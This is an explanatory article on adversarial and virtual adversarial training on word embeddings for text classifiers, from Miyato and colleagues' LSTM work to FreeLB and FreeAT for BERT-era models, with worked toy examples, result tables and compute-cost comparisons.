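# Adversarial training on word embeddings in BERT-era language processing

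## Why researchers perturbed word embeddings

Adversarial training on word embeddings is a way to train language-processing models. A word embedding is the vector of real numbers that represents a word, or part of a word, at a model's input. In each round, an algorithm shifts these vectors slightly in the direction that most raises the model's error, then adjusts the model so that its answer stays correct despite the shift. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) brought the method to text. Other researchers later applied it to BERT, a general-purpose language model from Google, and to BERT's successors. Most of them wanted better accuracy on ordinary test data, and defence against attackers was a secondary goal or not a goal at all. The technique returned in 2024 as a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get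 a chat model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse.

### From a sentence to a label

A model might have to decide whether the review "The film was dull" is positive or negative. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that first splits the text into word pieces from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. Common words are single pieces, and rarer words break into several. The software adds a special marker at the start and a separator at the end, so this sentence becomes six pieces.

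The simplest way to represent a word piece is a "one-hot" vector of 30,000 entries, with a 1 in the entry for that piece and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the embedding matrix, a table with one embedding for every piece in the vocabulary, picks out the piece's embedding. In the smaller version of BERT, an embedding has 768 numbers, which are learned in training like the model's other parameters. BERT then adds two more vectors to each embedding, one for the piece's position and one for whether it belongs to the first or second sentence of a pair.

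The six resulting vectors go into the encoder, a stack of 12 layers in which each position draws on information from all the others. The encoder outputs six new vectors, but classification uses only the one at the opening marker. A small added layer turns that vector into a score for each label, then converts the scores into probabilities, say 0.97 for "negative" and 0.03 for "positive". The loss is the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability. Here the correct label is "negative", so the loss is about 0.03. If the probability of "negative" fell to 0.60, the loss would rise to about 0.51.

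BERT is trained in two stages. In pre-training, Devlin and colleagues used about 3.3 billion words of unlabelled text from books and English Wikipedia. They hid 15% of the word pieces and trained the model to predict them from the words on both sides, and also to tell whether one passage really followed another. In fine-tuning, the added layer goes on top and training continues on one task's labelled examples, updating all the parameters. Devlin and colleagues reported that fine-tuning takes an hour or less on one of Google's specialised processors, or a few hours on an ordinary graphics processor. Most of the adversarial methods for BERT started as changes to fine-tuning.

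Researchers needed a common benchmark for such changes, and from 2018 they usually used GLUE, which Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled from nine existing English tasks. One task is to classify the sentiment of sentences from film reviews, and another, RTE, is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The training sets range from 634 to 393,000 examples, but each task has the same weight in the overall score, so a gain on a task with 2,500 examples raises the score as much as an equal gain on the largest. The larger version of BERT scored 80.5 on the public leaderboard, where the strongest earlier model, OpenAI's first GPT, had scored 72.8.

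### Small changes that raise the loss

The idea of training on worst-case changes came from computer vision. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that they could make a classifier mislabel a photograph by changing it so slightly that a person would hardly notice. In one demonstration, the classifier labeled a series of pictures correctly, but labeled them all "ostrich" once they were altered. They named such altered inputs adversarial examples. The vector added to the original input is called the perturbation, written δ.

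Researchers limit the size of a perturbation by choosing a norm, which is a rule that assigns a length to a vector, and a radius, written ε, which is the greatest length allowed under that norm. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used the max norm, which is the largest change to any single number in the input. This suits images because digital pictures often store each pixel in 8 bits and so discard any difference below 1/255 of the range. A classifier has no good reason to respond to a change too small to be stored.

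Goodfellow and colleagues also offered a reason why such tiny changes do harm. If a linear unit has *n* inputs and weights of average size *m*, then shifting every input by ε in the unfavourable direction moves the output by ε*mn*. No input changes by more than ε, but the total effect grows with the number of inputs. The embeddings of a 20-word-piece sentence contain 15,360 numbers in the smaller BERT, so the same arithmetic should apply to embedded text.

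Adversarial training turns the attack into a source of training data. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed it as one problem nested inside another, and Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, a paper named after its training algorithm, carried the formula over to embeddings:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(X,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f_{\theta}(X+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

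Here X is the sequence of embeddings for a sentence, y is the correct label, f is the model with parameters θ, L is the loss, and 𝔼 is the average over examples. The inner problem is to find the perturbation δ, within the radius, that raises the loss most. The outer problem is to change θ to reduce the loss at that worst point. Neither can be solved exactly for a neural network, so in practice training alternates between an approximate search for δ and an ordinary update of θ. Zhu and colleagues perturbed only the word-piece embeddings, not the position and sentence vectors. They computed the norm of δ over the whole sentence, as the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

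### The one-hot obstacle

The inner search is hard to apply to the text itself because it relies on the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each input number changes. A short step along the gradient turns an image into another image, but it turns a one-hot vector into one that matches no text, such as a vector with 0.98 in the place for "dull" and 0.02 in the place for "superb". The only valid change is to replace one word piece with another, and every replacement moves the one-hot vector the same Euclidean distance, √2, whether "dull" becomes "boring" or "superb". A limit on the perturbation's radius therefore either forbids every replacement or allows all of them, including the ones that reverse the meaning.

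Researchers can search over actual words instead, but this is awkward. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) point out in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* that swapping a letter or inserting a near-synonym isn't guaranteed to raise the loss. The number of combinations also grows exponentially with sentence length. A sentence of *m* words with *n* candidate substitutes each has (*n*+1)^*m* versions, or about 26 billion for ten words with ten substitutes each. Practical attacks use shortcuts such as greedy search, but these can still require a lot of computation inside a training loop.

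Embeddings remove the obstacle because they are real-valued. The encoder accepts any vector of the right length, so it can process an embedding for "dull" with each of its 768 entries moved by a thousandth. The backpropagation used in training also computes the gradient with respect to δ.

A drawback of perturbing embeddings is that nobody can read the result to check that its meaning is unchanged, the way a person can look at a perturbed photograph and confirm that it still shows a cat. Zhu and colleagues keep the norm of δ small "to preserve the semantics" and assume that the right answer does not change, which is a reasonable assumption at small radii.

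### What the authors wanted

A perturbed embedding maps to no word, and an attacker, who supplies text, presumably has no access to the embedding layer. Miyato and colleagues therefore wrote that their strategy was "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary", and proposed it exclusively as regularisation. Regularisation discourages a model from fitting chance features of its training examples, so that it does better on new ones. Their method does this by stabilising the classifier's output around each training example.

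Zhu and colleagues took a similar position three years later. They said they were studying the effect of adversarial training on generalisation, meaning performance on unseen data, rather than its security benefits, and that they had no interest in producing actual adversarial texts. They did remark that an adversary working on embeddings is strictly stronger than one working on text, since it can make changes that no text allows. However, stability within a small radius of a word's embedding may not protect a model when that word is replaced, because the new word's embedding may lie outside the radius used in training.

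Some researchers also sought robustness. In *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) aimed to improve both robustness and performance on ordinary test data. They cited an earlier finding that a BERT classifier of Yelp reviews fell from 95.6% accuracy on the standard test to 6.8% under attack. But their method also perturbed embeddings, and much of their evaluation used ordinary benchmarks.

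### The contrast with image classifiers

Using adversarial training to raise accuracy on clean (unperturbed) test data was odd by the standards of computer vision, where it had lowered that accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' normally trained network classified 95.2% of clean test images correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. Adversarial training reduced this to 87.3% but enabled the network to classify 45.8% correctly under a strong attack. Zhu and colleagues summarised the field's losses in clean accuracy as up to 10% on CIFAR-10 and 15% on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs.

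Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argued that such a loss can be unavoidable, and built an artificial task to prove it. One feature of each input agrees with the correct label 95% of the time. Many other features are each only weakly correlated with the label, but their average predicts it more than 99% of the time. An ordinary classifier will rely on the average. An adversary who may shift every feature slightly can push the average to the wrong side, but the single strong feature still predicts the label. A robust classifier must therefore rely on that feature and accept 95% accuracy. In this task, any classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack, however much data it trains on.

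Adversarial training appeared to improve performance on text, whereas it had reduced performance on images. Miyato and colleagues had used a version of the method to cut the error rate on film reviews from 7.39% to 5.91%, and Zhu and colleagues raised the GLUE score of the smaller BERT model from 78.3 to 79.4. The second gain is modest, and results on one of the nine tasks got slightly worse, but the image results had given no reason to expect any gain.

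The contrast between images and text is not absolute, since some early image results were also positive. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues reduced one network's test error from 0.94% to 0.84%. Tsipras and colleagues also saw a benefit on MNIST when training examples were few, but it shrank and then reversed as they added more. Scarce labels could therefore explain part of the gain in text, but they do not explain all of it. In the GLUE results of Zhu and colleagues, RTE, with 2,500 examples, gained 3.7 points, but the largest task, with 393,000, still gained 1.1, and film-review sentiment, with 67,000, gained only 0.1.

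Liu and colleagues suggested two other explanations but tested neither. The first is pre-training on unlabelled text, since the work that found a conflict had mostly used labelled data alone. Research on images gives this some support. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) found that adding unlabelled data through robust self-training improved both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The explanation also fits earlier work on text, where Miyato and colleagues had pre-trained their network. The second is that perturbed embeddings stay closer to realistic data than perturbed pixels do, so the model uses less of its capacity on inputs that never occur.

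Later comparisons complicate the second suggestion. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) reports that training on word substitutions, without perturbing embeddings, gave higher accuracy on unaltered text than normal training in all but two cases, so a gain does not require perturbed embeddings. However, a variant that took its substitutes from a masked language model tended to reduce accuracy. Altinisik and colleagues compared the approaches on sentiment analysis and found that perturbing embeddings significantly improved generalisation, while perturbing the text or adding altered examples before training gave better robustness.

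Researchers in the two fields also chose the radius differently. Mądry and colleagues fixed it in advance to define what the attacker may do, and accepted whatever clean accuracy resulted. Miyato and colleagues tuned it for the best performance on held-out data, and Zhu and colleagues listed a separate best value for each GLUE task. A radius tuned this way is unlikely to reduce clean accuracy much, because researchers would discard any value that did. Tsipras and colleagues, in contrast, found that clean accuracy on images declined as the adversary grew stronger. Tuning alone cannot make a harmful method helpful, but some of the disagreement between the two fields may arise because their researchers were asking different questions.

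## Choosing what the perturbation attacks: the label or the prediction

The perturbation in adversarial training raises a loss, so researchers first have to choose which loss. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) tried two on text. Their adversarial loss is the model's error on the correct label, so it requires labelled examples. Their virtual adversarial loss is the gap between the model's predictions with and without the perturbation, so it also works on unlabelled text, which is plentiful. One of their datasets had 15,564 labelled news articles for training and 668,640 unlabelled ones.

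### Attacking the label

For one labelled example, the adversarial loss is the maximum in the inner problem of adversarial training, here with the loss written out:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}\; -\log p(y\mid X+\delta;\theta)$$

Here p(y | X; θ) is the probability that the model gives to the correct label y. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow approximated the maximum with a method from the earlier work on images. Close to X the loss is nearly a straight line in every direction, so its value at X + δ is roughly its value at X plus the dot product g·δ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings. Among all vectors of length ε, the one that points along g makes this product largest:

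$$\delta_{\text{adv}}=\epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2},\qquad g=\nabla_X\big[-\log p(y\mid X;\theta)\big]$$

A single backward pass gives g. Training then minimises the sum of the ordinary loss and the loss at X + δ_adv, each averaged over the labelled examples.

Suppose a toy classifier has two weights, (3, 4), and a text consists of one word with the embedding (0.4, 0.2). The classifier's raw score, called the logit, is 3 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.2 = 2.0. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns this into a probability of 0.88 for "positive".

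If "positive" is the correct label, the loss is 0.127 and its gradient is (0.88 − 1) × (3, 4), or about (−0.36, −0.48). With a radius of 0.2, the perturbation is (−0.12, −0.16). It moves the embedding to (0.28, 0.04), lowers the logit to 1.0 and the probability to 0.73, and raises the loss to 0.313. This is the exact worst case because the toy model's logit is linear in the embedding, whereas in a deep network the same step gives only an estimate.

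The direction of the attack depends on the label. If the correct label were "negative", the gradient would point the other way, and the perturbation would raise the logit to 3.0 and the loss from 2.13 to 3.05.

### Attacking the prediction

The virtual adversarial loss replaces the label with the model's own output:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}\; \mathrm{KL}\big[\,p(\cdot\mid X;\theta)\,\big\|\,p(\cdot\mid X+\delta;\theta)\,\big]$$

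KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For distributions p and q, it is the sum over labels of p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)), which is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues introduced this loss in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015) and tested it on images. The word "virtual" refers to the model's current prediction, which is used in place of the unknown real label.

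In the toy classifier, lowering the logit from 2.0 to 1.0 changes the prediction from (0.88, 0.12) to (0.73, 0.27), a KL divergence of about 0.067. Raising the logit to 3.0 gives (0.95, 0.05), a divergence of only 0.041, because a probability that is already high has less room to rise. The worst perturbation is again (−0.12, −0.16), but this calculation did not use a label.

### Finding the worst direction

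The one-step solution for the adversarial loss does not work here. The divergence is zero at δ = 0 and can't go below zero, so δ = 0 is a minimum and the gradient there is zero. A straight-line approximation therefore gives no direction at all. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues moved to the next term in the Taylor expansion, which describes the curvature:

$$D(\delta)\approx\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta$$

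D(δ) is the divergence that δ causes, and H is the Hessian of D, the matrix of its second derivatives at δ = 0. An eigenvector of H is a direction that H stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretch factor. Among perturbations of length ε, the expression is largest along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, λ₁, where it equals ½ε²λ₁.

Computing that eigenvector directly is infeasible for text. The average film review in the IMDB dataset has 239 words, and Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow gave each word a 256-number embedding, so X has 61,184 values and H would have about 3.7 billion entries. The time to find the eigenvectors grows with the cube of the number of values in X.

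Power iteration avoids most of this work. Any random vector d is a mixture of the eigenvectors of H, and multiplying it by H stretches each part by its own eigenvalue. The part along the top eigenvector grows fastest, so repeated multiplication turns d towards it. The algorithm also never has to build H. For a small number ξ, the product Hd is approximately the gradient of the divergence at ξd, minus the gradient at zero, divided by ξ. The gradient at zero vanishes, and the division by ξ makes no difference once the algorithm rescales the result. With one iteration, the procedure has four steps:

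1. Draw a random vector d of length 1.
2. Add ξd to the embeddings and compute the divergence from the clean prediction.
3. Backpropagate to find the gradient g of that divergence with respect to the perturbation.
4. Use εg/‖g‖₂ as the perturbation.

The last step has the same form as the solution for the adversarial loss. The random first step is necessary because the gradient is zero when the perturbation is zero.

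Each extra iteration requires another backward pass, but extra iterations did not improve accuracy on images. In *Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labelled images and measured test errors of 14.18%, 14.19% and 14.25% with one, two and four iterations. They concluded that λ₁ must be much larger than the second eigenvalue in their networks, but warned that this might not hold for other models and data.

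One iteration should be enough when there are only two labels. H then equals p(1 − p) times the outer product of the logit's gradient with itself, so it has only one non-zero eigenvalue, and a single multiplication puts almost any starting vector on the correct axis. Three of the five text datasets that Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow used have two labels.

The right axis still leaves two opposite directions, and the quadratic approximation cannot choose between them, because δᵀHδ has the same value for δ and −δ. In the toy classifier it is

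$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\,\epsilon^2\|w\|_2^2=\tfrac{1}{2}\times0.105\times0.04\times25\approx0.0525$$

whether the logit falls to 1.0 or rises to 3.0, although the true divergences are 0.067 and 0.041. The random starting vector settles the sign. If d is (0.6, −0.8), it lowers the logit, so the gradient at ξd points along (−3, −4) and the algorithm finds the worse perturbation. If d is (−0.6, 0.8), the algorithm ends up with the milder one. Comparing the divergence at both ends would fix this, but the published algorithm omits that check. The omission probably does little harm, since the two values draw together as the radius shrinks, and fresh random draws will cover both signs over many training steps.

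In the same formula, the factor p(1 − p) makes the penalty largest when the predicted probability is 0.5. With the toy's weights and radius, the approximate penalty is 0.125 at a probability of 0.5, 0.0525 at 0.88 and 0.005 at 0.99. Training therefore pushes the decision boundary, the set of points where the probability is 0.5, away from the training examples, whether or not they have labels.

Miyato and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2017 with 8 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points on a plane. At first the classifier's boundary ran through clusters, so it gave different labels to points in the same cluster. Training pushed the boundary out of the clusters, and the classifier then gave every point in a cluster the label of its few labelled members. Unlabelled text can help in the same way if texts with nearby embeddings usually have the same label.

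### Holding the target and the scale fixed

The clean prediction, the perturbed prediction and the perturbation all depend on the parameters θ, so in principle the gradient should account for all three. Miyato and colleagues (2015) found that the derivative of the perturbation with respect to θ was volatile and that including it made the regularisation ineffective, so they treated the perturbation as a constant. They then treated the clean prediction as a constant too, and performance on new data improved further. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow adopted both simplifications for text, and noted that holding the clean prediction fixed also speeds up the computation.

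The toy classifier suggests why a fixed prediction helps. Training could shrink the divergence of 0.067 by raising the perturbed probability of 0.73 or by lowering the clean probability of 0.88. The derivative with respect to the perturbed logit is −0.150, and the derivative with respect to the clean logit is 0.105. If both could move, a large part of the update would make the model less confident about a prediction that may well be right. Holding the clean prediction fixed turns it into a target, like a label. (SMART, a later method for BERT, uses a symmetrised divergence instead.)

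The model can also escape the penalty by changing the scale of its embeddings. Suppose that training made the toy's embedding ten times larger, (4, 2), and its weights ten times smaller, (0.3, 0.4). The logit would still be 2.0, but a perturbation of length 0.2 could now lower it only to 1.9. The classifier would look far more robust without having learned anything. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow prevented this by normalising the embeddings:

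$$\bar{v}_k=\frac{v_k-\mathrm{E}(v)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(v)}}$$

Here v_k is the embedding of word k, and the mean and variance are taken over the vocabulary, with each word weighted by its frequency in the training texts. After normalisation, a given radius is always the same size relative to the spread of the embeddings.

Normalisation had little effect on the baseline, whose error on IMDB was 7.33% without it and 7.39% with it. The argument for normalisation is stronger than the evidence that it helps in practice. Sachan, Zaheer and Salakhutdinov (2019), in *Revisiting LSTM Networks for Semi-Supervised Text Classification via Mixed Objective Function*, trained with both losses but left normalisation out because accuracy fell in their first experiments with it. In theory, a model can weaken the perturbation by enlarging its embeddings, but one that starts from pre-trained embeddings may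 not enlarge them much during a short training run.

### Results on five datasets

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow tested the losses on an LSTM, a network that reads a text one word at a time and updates an internal state after each word. They first trained it as a language model on all the available labelled and unlabelled text. On their conference poster, they explained that this step matters because it gives the embeddings meaning, so that a perturbation can count as a change in semantics. They then trained the network as a classifier. The baseline had the same pre-training and also used dropout, which sets random entries of the embeddings to zero during training. They tuned the dropout rate and the radius separately for each dataset and method.

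The table gives the percentage of test texts that each version misclassified. "Both" means the sum of the two adversarial losses, with a shared radius.

| Dataset | Labelled texts | Unlabelled texts | Baseline | Adversarial | Virtual adversarial | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 50,000 | 7.39 | 6.21 | 5.91 | 6.09 |
| Elec (reviews of electronics) | 24,792 | 197,025 | 6.24 | 5.61 | 5.54 | 5.40 |
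| RCV1 (news articles, 55 topics) | 15,564 | 668,640 | 7.40 | 7.12 | 7.05 | 6.97 |
| DBpedia (Wikipedia pages, 14 categories) | 560,000 | none | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.76 | not reported |
| Rotten Tomatoes (snippets of film reviews) | 9,596 | 7,911,684 | 17.9 | 16.8 | 19.1 | 16.6 |

The adversarial loss reduced the error on every dataset, and the virtual adversarial loss reduced it further on four of the five. The gap between the two is small. On IMDB, the model trained with the virtual adversarial loss misclassified 75 fewer of the 25,000 test reviews than the one trained with the adversarial loss, and 370 fewer than the baseline. The best earlier result on IMDB was an error rate of 5.94%, from a more complex network that processed each text in both directions.

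Unlabelled reviews also reduced overfitting on IMDB. Late in training, the test loss began to rise for the baseline and for the model with the adversarial loss, but it stayed low with the virtual adversarial loss. The model with the adversarial loss, which was trained only on labelled reviews, eventually overfitted even the task of resisting perturbations, so its resistance carried over less well to new reviews.

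To test whether any disturbance of the embeddings could produce these gains, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow repeated the IMDB experiment with random Gaussian noise in place of the adversarial perturbations. The error was 7.20% with noise on labelled reviews and 6.78% with noise on both labelled and unlabelled reviews. Both errors are lower than the baseline's 7.39% but higher than those of every adversarial version.

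They attribute the difference to geometry. In a high-dimensional space, a random vector is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so it barely changes the loss. With 61,184 dimensions, a random vector's component along any given direction is typically about 1/247 of its length. Miyato and colleagues (2017) pointed out that noise penalises the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, while the virtual adversarial loss penalises only the largest one and so concentrates on the direction where the model is most sensitive.

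The control also shows that the adversarial direction accounts for only part of the improvement. Noise on labelled and unlabelled reviews reduced the error by 0.61 points, about two-fifths of the 1.48-point reduction from the virtual adversarial loss. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, reimplemented the methods and found the same order on IMDB, with error rates of 7.05% for the baseline, 6.44% for noise on all reviews, 6.12% for the adversarial loss and 5.69% for the virtual adversarial loss.

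The choice of baseline matters as well. Sachan and colleagues trained a simple bidirectional LSTM, with no adversarial loss or language-model pre-training, and reached 6.43% error on IMDB. They attributed most of this result to a larger vocabulary, careful preprocessing and fine-tuned pre-trained word embeddings. Ordinary improvements had therefore reduced error from 7.39% by almost as much as the adversarial loss had.

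That did not make the adversarial losses redundant, since Sachan and colleagues reduced the error to 4.32% by adding both of them and entropy minimisation, which trains the model to be confident on every example. They also used the test reviews, without their labels, as training data, so the further gain of 2.11 points has several possible causes.

### How "good" and "bad" moved apart

Training adjusts the embeddings along with the rest of the network, so Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow checked which words ended up close together. In the baseline, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good". Language-model pre-training gives the two words similar embeddings because they can describe the same nouns and so fit similar contexts. This is unhelpful for judging reviews, because a small change to an embedding can then reverse the meaning of a sentence.

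Both adversarial losses penalise a model whose prediction changes over such a short step. After training with the adversarial loss, "bad" was the 19th-nearest neighbour of "good", and with the virtual adversarial loss it was the 21st. The cosine distance between the two words, which is zero for vectors that point the same way, rose from 0.361 in the baseline to 0.463 and 0.464 respectively. Random noise raised it only to 0.377. Among the neighbours of "bad", "good" fell from 4th to 36th with either adversarial loss.

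The 15 nearest neighbours of "great" lay closer to it with the adversarial losses (at distances of 0.159 to 0.331) than in the baseline or with noise (0.244 to 0.399), so words of similar sentiment did not spread out in the same way. However, the weaker word "good" dropped from 3rd to 15th among these neighbours after virtual adversarial training, which suggests that the embeddings had also come to reflect how strongly a word expresses approval. Because the researchers picked out these few words, the examples illustrate a plausible mechanism but don't establish how much of the accuracy gain it explains.

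### The failure on Rotten Tomatoes

On Rotten Tomatoes, the virtual adversarial loss increased the error from 17.9% to 19.1%. This dataset has the fewest labelled examples of the five, and they average only 20 words. It came with no unlabelled text, so Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow added Amazon film reviews shorter than 25 words. Each training step used 64 labelled sentences for the ordinary loss and 512 texts for the virtual adversarial loss.

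They suspected that the loss on unlabelled text had overwhelmed the loss on labelled text, so that training favoured stable predictions over correct ones. A model can reduce the virtual adversarial loss to zero by giving the same probabilities for every text, and only the labelled examples prevent this. They added on their poster that the imbalance would cause "wrong label" propagation. If the model misclassifies one text in a cluster, training for stable predictions can spread the mistake to neighbouring texts, just as it can spread correct labels.

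The results with both losses fit this explanation. Adding the adversarial loss, which uses the correct labels, lowered the error to 16.6%, the best of the four versions. But Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow offered the explanation as speculation, and the batch sizes alone do not prove it. Each loss is an average over its batch, so a larger batch gives a steadier gradient without giving the loss more weight. The Amazon reviews may also have differed from the Rotten Tomatoes snippets in ways that made them less useful. The test set was also small, so the 1.2-point increase amounts to about 13 of its 1,066 sentences, although the researchers repeated the experiment on five random splits.

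Sato and colleagues did not see this failure when they ran the experiment with their own code on the same Amazon reviews. Their error was 17.36% for the baseline, 15.84% with the adversarial loss and 14.26% with the virtual adversarial loss. They used batches of 32 and stopped training according to performance on held-out data, whereas Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow had trained for a fixed 10,000 steps. Either difference could have limited the influence of the unlabelled loss. The method can therefore work with few labels and abundant unlabelled text, but its results then depend more on how researchers balance the losses and when they stop training.

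### When to use each loss

The virtual adversarial loss is the better choice when there is plenty of unlabelled text from the same kind of source as the labelled examples. The evidence is clearest on IMDB and Elec, where it beat the adversarial loss in both the original experiments and those of Sato and colleagues. The evidence on RCV1 is less clear. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow found a slight advantage for the virtual adversarial loss, but Sato and colleagues measured an error of 11.80% with it and 10.93% with the adversarial loss. Their baseline was weak, at 12.01%, because they lacked the resources to pre-train a large language model. The virtual adversarial loss uses the model's own predictions as targets, so poor predictions may explain why it gained so little.

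Combining the losses is a reasonable default when labels are scarce. The combination had the lowest error on Elec, RCV1 and Rotten Tomatoes with the standard one-directional LSTM, and on IMDB it was 0.18 points worse than the virtual adversarial loss alone. It also guards against the kind of failure seen on Rotten Tomatoes, because part of the added loss depends on correct labels.

When every training text has a label, neither loss is consistently better. On DBpedia, the virtual adversarial loss did better by 0.03 points in the original experiments and by 0.01 points in those of Sato and colleagues. Sato and colleagues also tested grammatical error detection, where the model labels each word as correct or incorrect and no unlabelled text was available. On a score that gives more weight to avoiding false alarms than to finding every error, the adversarial loss scored 42.28, the virtual adversarial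 loss 41.81 and the baseline 39.21.

The adversarial loss also requires less computation in this situation. It uses the gradient already computed in the backward pass for the ordinary loss, so each update takes two backward passes. The virtual adversarial loss takes three with one power iteration.

The virtual adversarial loss is the better choice when labels are unreliable. If someone has labelled the toy's positive word "negative", the adversarial loss pushes the logit up to 3.0 and then trains the model to answer "negative" there, which compounds the mistake. The virtual adversarial loss does not use the label, although the ordinary loss still does. *Context-based Virtual Adversarial Training for Text Classification with Noisy Labels* (2022) applies the method to such datasets. However, the virtual adversarial loss depends on the model's current prediction. Miyato and colleagues (2017)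 acknowledged that this prediction is a good substitute for the truth only when there are enough labelled examples to make the model mostly right.

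## Searching for the perturbation at an affordable cost

The single gradient step that Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow used only estimates the worst-case perturbation in a deep network. The gradient changes along the way, so several short steps usually reach a higher loss than one long one. But each step requires another pass through the network, which takes a lot of computation with a model as large as BERT. FreeLB, by Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, takes several steps but uses each pass to train the model as well.

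### Projected gradient ascent

The standard multi-step search is projected gradient ascent, which most papers call PGD, after the equivalent method for descent. For embeddings, Zhu and colleagues write each step as

$$\delta_{t+1}=\Pi_{\|\delta\|_F\le\epsilon}\left(\delta_t+\alpha\,\frac{g(\delta_t)}{\|g(\delta_t)\|_F}\right)$$

Here g(δ_t) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation, α is the step size, and ‖·‖_F is the same whole-sentence norm as before. The search usually starts from a random point inside the radius. Each step divides the gradient by its length and moves the perturbation a distance α in the gradient's direction. If the perturbation is then longer than ε, the projection Π shrinks it to length ε without changing its direction.

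Dividing the gradient by its length matters because the gradient nearly vanishes when the model gives the correct label a high probability. In the toy classifier of the previous section, the gradient has length 0.6 when that probability is 0.88, but only 0.05 when it is 0.99. Without the division, the step would be twelve times shorter in the second case.

That classifier has weights (3, 4), the embedding (0.4, 0.2), the correct label "positive" and a radius of 0.2. Suppose the search starts at zero with a step size of 0.1. The first step gives the perturbation (−0.06, −0.08) and lowers the logit from 2.0 to 1.5. The second gives (−0.12, −0.16) and a logit of 1.0. The third would give (−0.18, −0.24), which has length 0.3, so the projection scales it back to (−0.12, −0.16) and the logit stays at 1.0. The toy classifier's logit is linear, so one step of 0.2 would have reached the same perturbation.

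On images, Mądry and colleagues found that single-step adversarial training could fail at large radii. The network overfitted to the narrow set of perturbations it was trained on and had no resistance to a multi-step attack. At smaller radii, the loss was often close enough to linear for one step to be adequate.

Ascent can still stop at a local peak. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found many peaks that were far apart but had nearly the same loss. Zhu and colleagues ran a smaller test on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with more extensive pre-training. When they limited the perturbation to 1% of the norm of a sentence's embeddings, 100 random starts converged to almost the same loss. A long search therefore seems reliable from any starting point, but training is limited to two or three steps.

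### Counting the passes

In ordinary training, each update takes one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the parameter gradient. Below, "pass" means one such pair. Ascent with K steps takes K passes to build the perturbation, then one more to compute the parameter gradient at the final point. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, therefore estimate that it takes about K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, seven-step training took 5,418 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training.

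Standard ascent wastes much of this computation because it uses only the gradient for the input until its final pass. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains that the gradients for the input and the parameters share terms of the chain rule, so one backward pass can produce both. In the toy classifier, the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit is −0.119. Multiplying it by the weights gives the gradient for the embedding, and multiplying it by the embedding gives the gradient for the weights.

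Shafahi and colleagues developed an algorithm, which later papers call FreeAT, that uses each backward pass to update both the parameters and the perturbation. To allow several ascent steps, it trains on the same minibatch (the small group of examples behind each update) several times in a row. It makes correspondingly fewer rounds through the dataset, so the total number of backward passes is the same as in ordinary training.

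FreeAT took 785 minutes to train a network on CIFAR-10 with eight replays of each minibatch. The network classified 46.8% of test images correctly under a 20-step attack, slightly more than the 45.8% after seven-step training. On ImageNet, FreeAT with four replays was less accurate than two-step training under a 100-step attack (31.8% compared with 36.3%), but two-step training took 3.5 times as long.

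FreeAT is less attractive when the aim is clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 91.5% with two replays to 83.9% with ten. Stronger adversarial training may explain some of this decline, but Shafahi and colleagues found that accuracy also dropped sharply when they replayed minibatches many times without any perturbation. FreeAT remains in use for image classifiers. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) adopted it to reduce the computation needed for training, and *SORA* (2026) includes it as a baseline with eight replays.

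### Stale gradients and the delayed update

Zhu and colleagues identified another weakness in FreeAT, which they call the stale gradient problem. The algorithm computes the gradients for both the parameters and the perturbation at their old values, then updates both. As a result, the new perturbation is designed to attack the old parameters, and the new parameters are trained to resist the old perturbation.

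Suppose an update changed the toy model's weights from (3, 4) to (4, 3), a much larger change than usual. The best perturbation of length 0.1 against the old weights is (−0.06, −0.08). It lowers the new logit by 0.48, while the best perturbation of that length against the new weights would lower it by 0.50. The loss is small here, but Zhu and colleagues suggest that the problem may grow with the step size. They did not measure it separately from FreeAT's final scores.

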